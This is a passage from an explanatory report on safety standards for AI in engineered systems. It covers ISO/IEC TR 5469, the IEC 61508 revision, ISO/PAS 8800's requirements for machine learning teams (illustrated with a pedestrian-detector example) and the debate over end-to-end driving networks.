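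Kurd and Kelly doubted that anyone could show this by testing a network as a black box. They instead used a hybrid network that stores what it learns as fuzzy rules, which engineers can read and confine within fixed limits. They applied it to controlling aircraft engines, where the inputs are a few physical quantities. The approach is hard to apply to camera images, because no one can write a useful limit for a single pixel.

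NASA went as far as testing a neural network in flight. Its research followed a crash at Sioux City in 1989, when an airliner lost the use of all its control surfaces and the crew had to steer with engine thrust. In 1995 NASA landed a large MD-11 jet using only thrust for control, with a computer translating the pilot's usual commands into engine settings. In the early 2000s it fitted a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the controls in flight. According to Ladkin, the aims were to let the pilot fly normally after some control surfaces had stopped working, for example through battle damage, and to allow manoeuvres beyond what standard controls could achieve.

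Engineers verified such controllers by simulating huge numbers of randomly chosen flight conditions. Unlike a car company, they could also count on having a human pilot in each aircraft and on flying over a thinly populated part of the Mojave Desert, away from obstacles and bystanders.

### Classes and usage levels

In January 2024 ISO and the IEC published a joint technical report on AI in functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. A technical report contains advice rather than requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts may still treat it as the profession's view of how things should be done.

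The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows which additional methods would be.

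One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are class I, since a reviewer can check them like any other code, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. A simple formula learned from data can also be class I if engineers can analyse and verify it, because they can then treat it as ordinary engineering knowledge.

The other half of the scheme is the usage level, which describes what the AI is for. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the report:

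| Level | Use of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A network whose output makes a car brake |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes braking code |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test scenarios to an engineer |
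| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network that makes emergencies rarer |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A voice assistant isolated from the brakes |

For class I technology, existing standards are enough at every level. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs extra requirements suited to the level. According to the report, no adequate set of requirements is known for class III technology at these levels. At level D any class is acceptable, because the safety of the car depends on the separation, which engineers can check by ordinary methods. Only level D technology may keep learning after release.

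### Three systems in the scheme

One of the two examples TR 5469 works through is a car with a "mission layer" that drives and a "protection layer" that can order a protective stop. A neural network interprets the camera images. The network is part of a safety-related system that can act without human approval, so its level is A1, and TR 5469 puts it in class II.

The other example is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A network estimates the distance to each point in the robot's camera images. Ordinary software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and, if necessary, stops the motor. The network is again A1 and class II. Everything except the network and its distance estimates can be validated under existing standards.

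Level C is harder to recognise. Suppose a network at a chemical plant notices early signs of overheating and slows the reactor down, so that the emergency pressure switch has less to do. The numbers here are invented. The switch fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and without the network there are ten emergencies a year, so the expected number of dangerous failures is

$$10 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.01 \text{ a year},$$

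or one in 100 years. With the network there are only two emergencies a year, and one dangerous failure in 500 years.

If the plant is acceptably safe at one failure in 100 years, the network is a bonus and belongs at level C. If the owner needs the figure of one failure in 500 years to justify running the plant, the network is performing part of the safety function and belongs at A1. Because the same software can belong at either level, an assessor has to read the safety case before assigning one, and should be suspicious if a network described as a bonus is later counted in the risk calculation.

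### From properties to acceptance criteria

For class II technology, TR 5469 offers a procedure called the three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from data and human expertise (the stage that includes training), and processing new inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, engineers list the properties they want, break them into topics, find methods that address each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. They then have to show, in an overall argument such as a safety case, that these criteria agree with the general limit on risk.

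The report lists seven properties for the car's camera network. One is specifiability, which concerns how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. Others include whether the network can handle cases between its training examples, whether it is operating on the kind of data it was trained on, and whether small disturbances change its output.

The report then applies specifiability to the training stage. The team specifies how much data it needs, what kinds of data, and how people should label it. In the example, two people independently label every image, and a third also labels a random 10%. The available methods are selecting images by hand and active learning, in which the network helps choose which images people should label next.

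These are sensible ways to build a dataset, but none of them determines how many pedestrians the network may miss. The report still puts the network in class II because engineers can find methods for each property. Class II therefore means that acceptance is possible, though a particular network may still fail to achieve it.

It also makes the boundary with class III uncertain. Most teams could find some published method for every property on their list. Assessors have to judge whether those methods reduce the risk enough, and two assessors could reasonably put the same network in different classes.

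### Going through the old tables

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row. Salay and colleagues had done something similar for ISO 26262 seven years earlier. Formally the annex covers only class I technology, but many of its comments are about trained models:

| Measure in IEC 61508-3 | Comment in TR 5469 |
|---|---|
| Tracing system requirements to software requirements | Works for the libraries, but is sometimes difficult for a model |
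| Coding standards | Work for the libraries, but are very difficult to apply to a model |
| Full branch coverage and MC/DC | Possible for the code that describes a model, but less informative than usual |
| Limit on module size | Count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Graceful degradation | Reduce the function when the output becomes less certain |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate |
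| AI for fault correction | Under review for future editions |

The most common verdict in the annex is that a measure also applies to AI. This is more favourable than the count by Salay and colleagues, partly because the annex's verdicts often refer to the code around the network.

The comment on traceability is more useful. It repeats the familiar objection that nobody can list every kind of pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair, but adds that existing standards for person-detecting sensors avoid this problem by requiring, for instance, that a certain number of pixels or measurements return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace such a requirement whether or not the sensor uses AI.

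This helps the warehouse robot much more than it helps SMIRK. The robot's network estimates distances, which a tester can check with a laser. SMIRK's network has to tell a person from a traffic cone, and no instrument measures that. The report puts the robot and the car in the same class, although the robot's network is much easier to specify.

### Ladkin's adaptive controller

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, published an objection the year the report appeared. He quotes a description of AI as a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce outputs such as predictions. He compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm queries. In this picture, the algorithm is like an ordinary software library, so engineers can often check it under IEC 61508.

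NASA's F-15 doesn't fit that description. Its controller doesn't query a model, because its designers decided in advance what information it receives, and it produces commands for the control surfaces instead of predictions. The neural network is part of the controller, so existing standards can't cover the controller as they would a library. A wrong command could also crash the aircraft. Ladkin concludes that the functional safety of adaptive controllers remains unaddressed.

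Part of this objection no longer applies to the published text. The final report describes AI as a model plus its parameters, which hold the results of training. The model computes an output from the parameters and the inputs. A neural network controller fits this description. Even the wording Ladkin quotes gives a prediction only as an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges.

The objection about feedback is still a good one. When a controller moves an aircraft, it changes the next sensor readings, so an error can build up over several steps. A note in TR 5469 acknowledges that its three-stage diagram leaves out such loops, for systems that "change the real-world situation", such as a braking car. The F-15's network also kept learning in flight, which the scheme allows only at level D, where the AI can't affect safety. Adaptive flight control therefore has a place in the report's scheme,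 but can't be approved under it.

Ladkin would judge a model by three properties: whether its task has definite answers, whether its outputs are correct, and whether it can supply reasons for them. "Pedestrian" is a vague category, but a pedestrian detector can still be accurate, and accuracy on the inputs it will receive in use matters most for safety.

### Can a network have a SIL?

Jens Braband of Siemens and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland raised a more basic problem in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. Many AI models, particularly machine learning models, are statistical, so they are wrong some of the time even when everyone has done their work properly. Braband and Schäbe argued that part of the failure rate a SIL allows for random hardware failures must therefore cover the model's errors.

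If the hardware uses half of the SIL 1 allowance of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the network is allowed one in 200,000 hours. At SIL 4 it is allowed one in 200 million hours, a rate no realistic test could confirm. The proposal describes networks accurately, but it makes high SILs practically unreachable for a network without an independent backup.

IEC 61508 has long accepted statistical evidence about software in special cases. The 1997 draft recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. The 2000 edition of Part 7 also lets a team trust an existing software module because of its record in use. To support a failure rate below one in 100,000 uses with 99.9% confidence, the module needs 690,000 runs, which follows from

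$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.001)}{10^{-5}} \approx 690{,}000.$$

The record counts only if the module's specification hasn't changed, the module has been in use for at least a year in different applications, and it has had no safety-related failures. Engineers must also know what demands those applications placed on it. A trained network could in principle meet these conditions, but a developer who retrains it every few months would struggle to meet them. A pedestrian detector that has missed people in service would not qualify.

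TR 5469 partly agrees with Braband and Schäbe. It describes probabilistic testing as suitable for AI, and calls for a target probability and a systematically specified test set. It doesn't give a target for each SIL or explain how to divide a failure rate between the network and the hardware, so it leaves their main question unanswered.

### Binding text and the third edition

A technical report can't contain requirements, so ISO and the IEC began turning the material into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 is meant to contain the requirements, and Part 3 contains examples. According to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

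The IEC was revising IEC 61508 at the same time. In February 2025 it sent national committees a draft of the software part for a vote that closed in May, according to its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The change on AI is in the scope of Part 1, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft standard applies to class I software and, in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440, to class II. It uses the term "software technology class" and mentions AI only in a note.

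The draft is a real change of position. Under the old table, an engineer could use AI for fault correction at SIL 2 only by justifying an exception, and had no guidance on a pedestrian detector. Under the draft, a class II detector is within the scope of the standard, and the engineer can follow TS 22440. How well this works depends on TS 22440, because IEC 61508 itself gives no method for deciding whether a network is reliable enough.

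The draft scope of Part 1 gives class III software no such route. It mentions class III only in a note, which allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs software of any class. A chip could therefore have a SIL while the network running on it has none. This is reasonable, because the chip's random failures don't depend on what the network has learned. But it could mislead a buyer who sees "SIL 3" on an AI computer and assumes it covers the network's decisions.

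The draft scope of Part 3 is less clear. In BSI's copy, it "does apply" to class I, but classes II and III are only listed after a semicolon, without a statement of whether it applies to them. A literal reading might bring class III into the standard. This is unlikely because Part 1 sets extra conditions even for class II, and it would be odd to accept class III, the least understood technology, without any conditions.

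Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which lists the edition as in development. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects publication in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force and the wording on class III is not final.

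IEC's summary of Part 1 describes the change only as a clarification of the scope on AI. The summaries of Part 3 and Part 7 list other revisions, such as new rules for software development tools, but don't mention AI, so they don't show whether the old row on fault correction remains. If it does, the third edition could, without contradiction, cover trained networks and still advise against AI that repairs faults, because the row was never about trained networks.

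### A narrower line on the railways

A change in the scope of IEC 61508 doesn't automatically reach every industry. Railway software, for example, has its own European standard. The 2011 version, EN 50128, advised against AI for fault correction at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which was stricter than the IEC table. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023.

The railway standard is still more restrictive about AI than the draft of IEC 61508, even after an amendment in 2026. A supplier whose obstacle detector meets the IEC's requirements for class II therefore can't assume that a railway assessor will accept it. Railways have less need to adopt AI quickly because signalling already keeps trains apart without having to recognise obstacles in camera images, whereas self-driving cars have no equivalent system to fall back on.

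## What does ISO/PAS 8800 ask of a machine learning team?

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's own document on AI, in December 2024, eleven months after TR 5469. It has 172 pages and applies to safety-related AI in series production vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard, but a company that claims to conform to it still has to meet its requirements.

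ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) requires each team to build an assurance argument, the document's term for a safety case, for its own project. It does not specify how good a network must be. Its introduction says that AI has so many uses, and changes so quickly, that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, either for the development process or for the product.

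Suppose a carmaker wants to put a detector like SMIRK's into a production car and use it at dusk as well as in daylight. The numbers in this example are invented.

### What stays under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle analyze hazards and risks, following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving. They decide which mistakes are dangerous and give the machine learning team a safety requirement. In this example, the detector may miss at most one in 1,000 pedestrians who enter the car's path at dusk.

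ISO 26262 still applies to the ordinary software around the network. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers a hand-written component that prepares the camera images, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system as a whole. ISO 21448 also applies because the detector depends on a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 has a wider scope than ISO 21448, since it also covers AI that doesn't interpret road scenes, such as AI that tunes an engine.

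A component without an ASIL may still need this work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software misjudges the road, the function may switch on in the wrong place. The four Qualcomm engineers conclude that ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management for this hazard, because the driver remains responsible for the car. But they rate the possible injuries S2 and the controllability C2, and for those ratings the table in ISO 26262 gives no ASIL only if drivers are rarely in the situation. Under ISO 21448, the team must also assess the remaining risk, given the same ratings. The engineers assume for their example that this risk is too high, so they require several kinds of sensing to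 confirm that the car is on a permitted road.

### Three ways to miss the same pedestrian

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model, which helps a team trace a dangerous event back to its root cause. In its summary of the scope, ISO names three sources of trouble in an AI component. Any of them could make the detector miss a man in a dark coat:

| Source | What might have happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
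| Output insufficiency | The training images showed few dark coats at dusk | Better data, or a limit on when the function operates |
| Systematic error | A programmer swapped two colour channels in the code that prepares the images | Correct the code |
| Random hardware error | A memory fault changed one of the network's numbers | Memory that detects such faults |

The established methods of ISO 26262 deal with the programming mistake and the memory fault. For the coats missing from the data, the causal model extends the reasoning of ISO 21448 by tracing the insufficiency back to that gap. A team can act at any point between the gap and the failure to brake, for instance by collecting more images or adding a second sensor.

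The model also classifies errors by their effect on safety, so the team can set aside single missed frames and concentrate on misses that last long enough to delay braking.

### A lifecycle with loops

Nobody knows before training whether a network can meet a particular requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore keeps the structure of the V-model but lets teams repeat parts of it. Skoglund and colleagues say a team might have to go back to the vehicle engineers because it can't find suitable data, the network performs poorly in new conditions, or the evidence is too weak. The vehicle engineers can then change the requirement, restrict the operating conditions or add another sensor.

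The machine learning team must report every requirement that the AI system doesn't fully meet or meets for only some inputs, according to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Hawkins, a University of York researcher who sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO one, wrote this worked example for BSI. The rule is useful because the people who trained a network often know its weaknesses long before anyone else.

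The team starts the assurance argument early and adds to it in every phase. Annex B contains an example argument for supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the right answers. The argument uses "assurance claim points", places where the team has to justify an assumption, a step in the reasoning or a piece of evidence. The annex headings in the final draft, which ISO circulated in August 2024, include an example of each.

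Meeting numerical targets is only part of such an argument. A test can show whether the detector misses more than one pedestrian in 1,000, but the result applies to real evenings only if the test evenings resemble them, the labels are correct, and nobody in the test recordings also appeared in the training data. The team has to argue for each of these points, using records of where and when it filmed, how it checked the labels and who had access to the files. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 still fails the target, however carefully the team documents its data collection.

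### Turning the requirement into a score

Next, the team defines the input space, the range of inputs for which the requirement holds. Hawkins divides this into a semantic part, which describes the world, and a syntactic part, which describes the data. For the detector, the semantic part might be people standing, walking or running 10 to 80 metres ahead, in dry weather or light rain, with at least 10 lux of light. The syntactic part might be colour images of 1280 by 720 pixels, taken at ten frames a second by one model of camera at a fixed height.

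The team also needs a metric and a threshold. Annex H describes the usual machine learning metrics, but average precision, like recall, doesn't show whether misses are consecutive. The team instead counts a pedestrian as overlooked after five missed frames in a row. The threshold is one overlooked pedestrian in 1,000 encounters.

Hawkins derives similar requirements for a network that detects stop signs:

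| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A maximum number of missed signs per 1,000 miles |
| AI system | Correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, few false reports, and a position within 1.2 metres of the true one |
| Network | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions |
| Data | Images of each viable combination of those conditions |

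Hawkins gives no figure for the vehicle-level limit and doesn't show how it leads to 95%. The percentage has the same weakness as recall, because a network could reach it by missing one frame in 20 of every sign, which would be harmless, or by missing one sign in 20 entirely. Hawkins notes that the system architect can specify how many detections each sign needs, and that rule would distinguish the two cases.

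The score of 0.90 also needs more explanation. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false reports and badly placed boxes, so a network can make up for doing badly on one by doing well on another. Hawkins says the team must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all the original requirements, including the limit of 1.2 metres, but the example doesn't include this calculation.

Before training starts, the team must also justify its choice of AI technology and decide which other measures will reduce the risk. Annex G has about 15 pages of options, including redundant components, training methods that make a network less sensitive to disturbances, and ways to detect unfamiliar inputs.

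### The dataset lifecycle

The chapter on data is the longest in the document, at about 16 pages. ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much as ISO 26262 treats software, with requirements, a design and separate checks. For the dusk requirement, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Finds that only 150 of 40,000 recorded encounters show someone in dark clothes at dusk |
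| Requirements | Asks for at least 2,000 such encounters with at least 500 different people |
| Design | Chooses the roads and months for filming, and assigns each person to either training or testing |
| Implementation | Films the encounters and labels the images |
| Verification | Counts the encounters and checks a random sample of labels |
| Validation | Checks that the people filmed resemble those where the car will be on sale |
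| Maintenance | Adds recordings from cars on the road and repeats the checks |

The team must be able to trace each dataset requirement to an AI safety requirement. An assessor who asks why the company filmed 500 people in dark coats can follow the link to the limit of one overlooked pedestrian in 1,000. But the number is still a judgement, because nobody can calculate how many examples a network needs.

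Hawkins sorts the data requirements for stop signs under the same four headings as AMLAS, which also came from York. The images come from German roads, so the team removes images of signs that British roads don't have. It also finds too few images with heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.

The requirement for "each viable combination" of conditions is much harder to meet. The list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, which makes

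$$4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 images of each kind. That isn't enough for one image per combination, even before the team sets a fifth aside for internal tests. Some combinations are not viable, and synthetic images can fill some of the gaps. In practice, a team has to decide which combinations matter and defend that choice in its argument.

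### Testing the detector and explaining its failures

Under ISO/PAS 8800, teams derive test cases with methods from the software part of ISO 26262, such as analysing the requirements, grouping equivalent inputs, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors. These are mostly the black-box methods that Salay and colleagues found usable for networks in 2017. The team tests components alone and then together, and every test case needs a pass/fail criterion. In Hawkins's example, the criterion applies to a score over many images, so the network can miss some signs and still pass. This was hard to reconcile with how ISO 26262 treats failed software tests.

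For the detector, people outside the development team record 3,000 new encounters at dusk. If the network overlooks nobody, the rule of three supports the limit of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This test is harder to pass than it looks. A network that overlooks only one pedestrian in 5,000 is five times better than required, but its chance of failing is

$$1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{3{,}000} \approx 45\%.$$

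If the test used 6,300 encounters and allowed up to two failures, it would support the same limit, and the same network would fail it only about 13% of the time, but the company would have to pay for twice as much filming.

If the first version fails to detect five people, a safety analysis has to explain the failures. Skoglund and colleagues describe its three tasks as estimating the effect on safety, finding the root cause, and choosing measures against it. Teams can adapt established techniques such as fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Annex E gives an example of another technique, STPA, developed by Leveson, the critic of safety cases.

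The engineers find that four of the five people wore dark coats. They then find that the annotators had skipped people who were barely visible in the training images, so the network had learned to treat such people as background. More images with the same labelling mistake would have made this worse. The team corrects the labels, retrains the network and tests it on 3,000 new encounters. It can't reuse the old encounters because it chose the correction after studying them.

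Sometimes a network meets its requirement only under certain conditions. Hawkins's stop-sign network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. If heavy fog exceeds that level, the team has to tell the vehicle engineers, who might limit how much fog the system is allowed to operate in. Hawkins also wants the network to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the example includes no results for human drivers.

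The last check, AI system safety validation, takes place with the AI system installed in the larger system. It must confirm that the AI system meets the vehicle engineers' requirement there, not only on recorded images.

### Monitoring, retraining and tools

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires measures after launch. A monitor for the detector could measure the ambient light and warn the driver that pedestrian braking is unavailable below 10 lux, where the tested input space ends. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a more elaborate monitoring framework, FAME, which links each safety goal to a formal rule, the monitor's verdicts and a log that auditors can read. The paper presents FAME as a way to satisfy the document's clauses on operation, but this is the developers' own judgement, and an assessor might disagree.

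The company also collects data from the field. Cars save a recording when the driver brakes hard or when the radar tracks a person-sized object that the camera network doesn't report, and engineers check whether the network overlooked someone. A network that just meets its requirement would overlook about 20 people in 20,000 encounters at dusk, and would overlook 30 or more only about 2% of the time. The company decides in advance to retrain the network if the count reaches 30.

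ISO lists revalidation, reapproval and redeployment as the steps that follow retraining. Ullrich and colleagues point out that earlier proofs and validation no longer count for the changed network. Hawkins's team can therefore shorten training by starting with the weights of a network that once worked in an autonomous truck, but the truck's test results provide little evidence about the new network.

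The final chapter covers confidence in the tools used for training. If a software library stretches every image without an error message, the network learns from distorted images of people, and tests that use the same library may not reveal the problem. ISO gives no specific guidance on tools that use AI. This gap already matters in Hawkins's example, where generative AI adds the glare and rain to the synthetic images and the team checks only a random sample.

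### A network that estimates battery charge

Hawkins's example is a demonstration on paper. Skoglund and colleagues, at RISE, ran experiments on an existing network that uses voltage, current and temperature to estimate how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

One proposal is a monitor/actuator pair, in which the monitor uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates from the network. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. Unless the monitor can catch all of the network's dangerous failures, the network must also meet some of the safety requirements.

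The group froze single bits of the network's input data at 0 or 1, as a broken sensor or memory cell might. Frozen bits in the voltage data caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by those in the current data. Freezing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but this distortion affected the estimate least. The engineers therefore couldn't predict the error in the estimate from the size of the input distortion alone.

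The way computers store numbers explains part of the pattern. The network's inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each is stored as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. Freezing one bit of the exponent at 1 turns 0.8 into 1.6, and freezing the neighbouring bit at 1 turns 0.4 into 1.6. A range check would catch both errors. Freezing a higher bit at 0 turns 0.8 into almost 0, which is within the permitted range, so the monitor would need to compare the value with another sensor. One frozen voltage bit had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, so a short test on a full battery would have missed it.

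The results support adding a monitor, but frozen sensor values are a classic hardware fault that ISO 26262 already covers. The network's training data contained only six mixed discharge cycles, and the group tested it at room temperature, so the experiments don't show how well the network would work with an old battery in winter. ISO/PAS 8800 adds questions of that kind. The group left the monitor for future work.

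### Who divides the risk?

The vehicle engineers set the limit of one overlooked pedestrian in 1,000, and ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't explain how they should arrive at it. Werling and colleagues consider this a serious gap. The document assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its components. They say no such conversion is available for Level 3 systems, such as the BMW traffic-jam system they worked on.

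The division strongly affects the machine learning team's work. Suppose the company accepts one overlooked pedestrian in 100,000 for the camera and the radar together, and the two fail independently. It could allow the camera one miss in 1,000 and the radar one in 100, or the reverse. The camera team would need 3,000 encounters without a failure under the first division, but only 300 under the second.

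Werling and colleagues find no method for initially dividing the risk in ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. A defender of ISO/PAS 8800 can reply that the division is a job for the vehicle engineers, and that the duty to report unmet requirements gives them a reason to revise it. Such feedback helps to correct a bad division, but the engineers still need a method for the first one, which Werling and colleagues' statistical framework is meant to provide. Most of the framework applies equally to trained and hand-written components, although trained ones need extra precautions against overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely.

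Others find the document too general. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares several standards and considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on machine learning risks, but concludes that even together the standards don't fully cover the weaknesses of deep networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 gives value alignment only a few short sections.

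Some of this generality is justified, because the same document has to cover an engine controller and a pedestrian detector, and no single error rate would suit both. ISO could have set separate limits for common functions, but in 2024 it would have had little evidence for choosing them. Without such limits, two companies can both conform while their detectors differ greatly in quality, as is also possible under UL 4600.

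### The search for numbers

A new ISO project is meant to set some limits. The Chinese state broadcaster CRI reported on 8 September 2026 that experts from China and the United States would lead it jointly, with colleagues from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere (*China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, 2026). According to the report, existing international standards on AI safety in cars offer only general principles and guidance.

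Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said the main goal is to establish quantitative indicators, along with measures to control risk from analysis to operation. Li gave a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident in 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems for different scenarios. Werling and colleagues say ISO/PAS 8800 lacks this step.

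The report doesn't define "incident". At 25 miles per hour, a limit of one incident per 10,000 hours works out to one every 250,000 miles. American drivers had about one reported crash every 526,000 miles in the figures Kalra and Paddock used, so if "incident" meant a crash, the limit would allow about twice as many crashes as human drivers had. The term probably includes less serious failures. The limit would at least be testable. By the rule of three, supporting it takes 30,000 hours without an incident, which 100 cars driving day and night could cover in less than two weeks.

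It isn't clear which document will contain these numbers. The German standards body DIN lists a project with a similar theme, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, which began on 2 June 2026. But that is a technical report, so it can't set binding limits, and it may not be the project Li described. A companion report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began on the same day.

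A full international standard will replace ISO/PAS 8800. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and registered the first two parts of its successor on 7 October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will contain general requirements and a lifecycle for any kind of AI. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning, so engineers who want more specific rules for neural networks will have to wait for them.

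A United Nations working group on AI in vehicles is already preparing a reference document that describes practices from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

ISO 26262 is also due for a third edition. Work on the software part began in October 2024, according to DIN's project entry for *Road vehicles*. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools. The ballot runs until early January 2027, so the 2018 edition remains current for now. The draft scope of Part 8 still excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 and the new AI standard will therefore still cover cases such as a network overlooking a man in a dark coat while every component works correctly.

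## Can the new standards cover end-to-end networks and language models?

A team can write a requirement for a pedestrian detector because the detector performs one task. An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions and has no separate part for detecting pedestrians. In 2017 Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components, with people still designing the architecture that connects them.

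ISO 26262 assumes that a system consists of parts with separate functions, so that an assessor can understand it piece by piece. Parts of a trained network may also have separate functions, but these functions emerge during training, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. If engineers assigned a requirement to "the part that finds lanes", the next version might have no such part. Assigning requirements to the network's layers instead wouldn't solve this, because training also determines what each layer does.

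### Seventy-two hours of driving

Salay and colleagues cited the example of an experiment at the chipmaker Nvidia. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network with 250,000 parameters to steer from a single camera. For each image, training reduced the squared difference between the network's steering command and the human driver's. Nobody labelled lanes or road edges. Because a network that learns only from good driving can't recover from its own mistakes, the team added images that showed the car off-centre or at an angle, paired with steering that would bring it back within two seconds.

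On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in simulation, the driver took over about once every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles on a multi-lane highway without a takeover.

Bojarski and colleagues argued that engineers choose intermediate steps such as lane detection because people can easily interpret them, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. Training everything together lets the whole network adapt to the final goal. But they wrote that nobody can cleanly separate the part of the network that recognises features from the part that steers, and they left methods for verifying the network to later work.

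### What four developers use now

Tesla has gone furthest in this direction. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasted its end-to-end network with the separate perception, planning and control modules of most competitors. Customers have to supervise the system, which "does not make the vehicle autonomous", according to a footnote in Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026). But by April 2026 Tesla was also running robotaxis without supervision in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Su (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, puts their total at nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) by the end of September. That is less than 1% of Waymo's driverless distance. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla has promised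 unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for 2027.

Wayve has worked on end-to-end driving since 2017. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, founded it because he believed one large network would outperform hand-coded modules, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve planned robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and a rollout in privately owned cars from 2027, starting with a hands-off system that drivers still supervise, according to an announcement published by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, one of its investors.

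Nvidia's current software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines both approaches. Nvidia describes an end-to-end system for the core driving task and a parallel "classical safety stack" that keeps the car within defined limits. This is also a supervised system. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that Nvidia's robotaxi, van and truck projects in Europe were not yet in full commercial service in October 2026.

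Waymo publicly opposes "pure" end-to-end driving. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in saying that newcomers can't take a shortcut, and its own design is closer to theirs than its argument suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its main model end to end, so that training can use errors in the final output to adjust every part of it. But the model also produces an explicit list of objects, their attributes and the road layout, and separate software checks each path before the car follows it.

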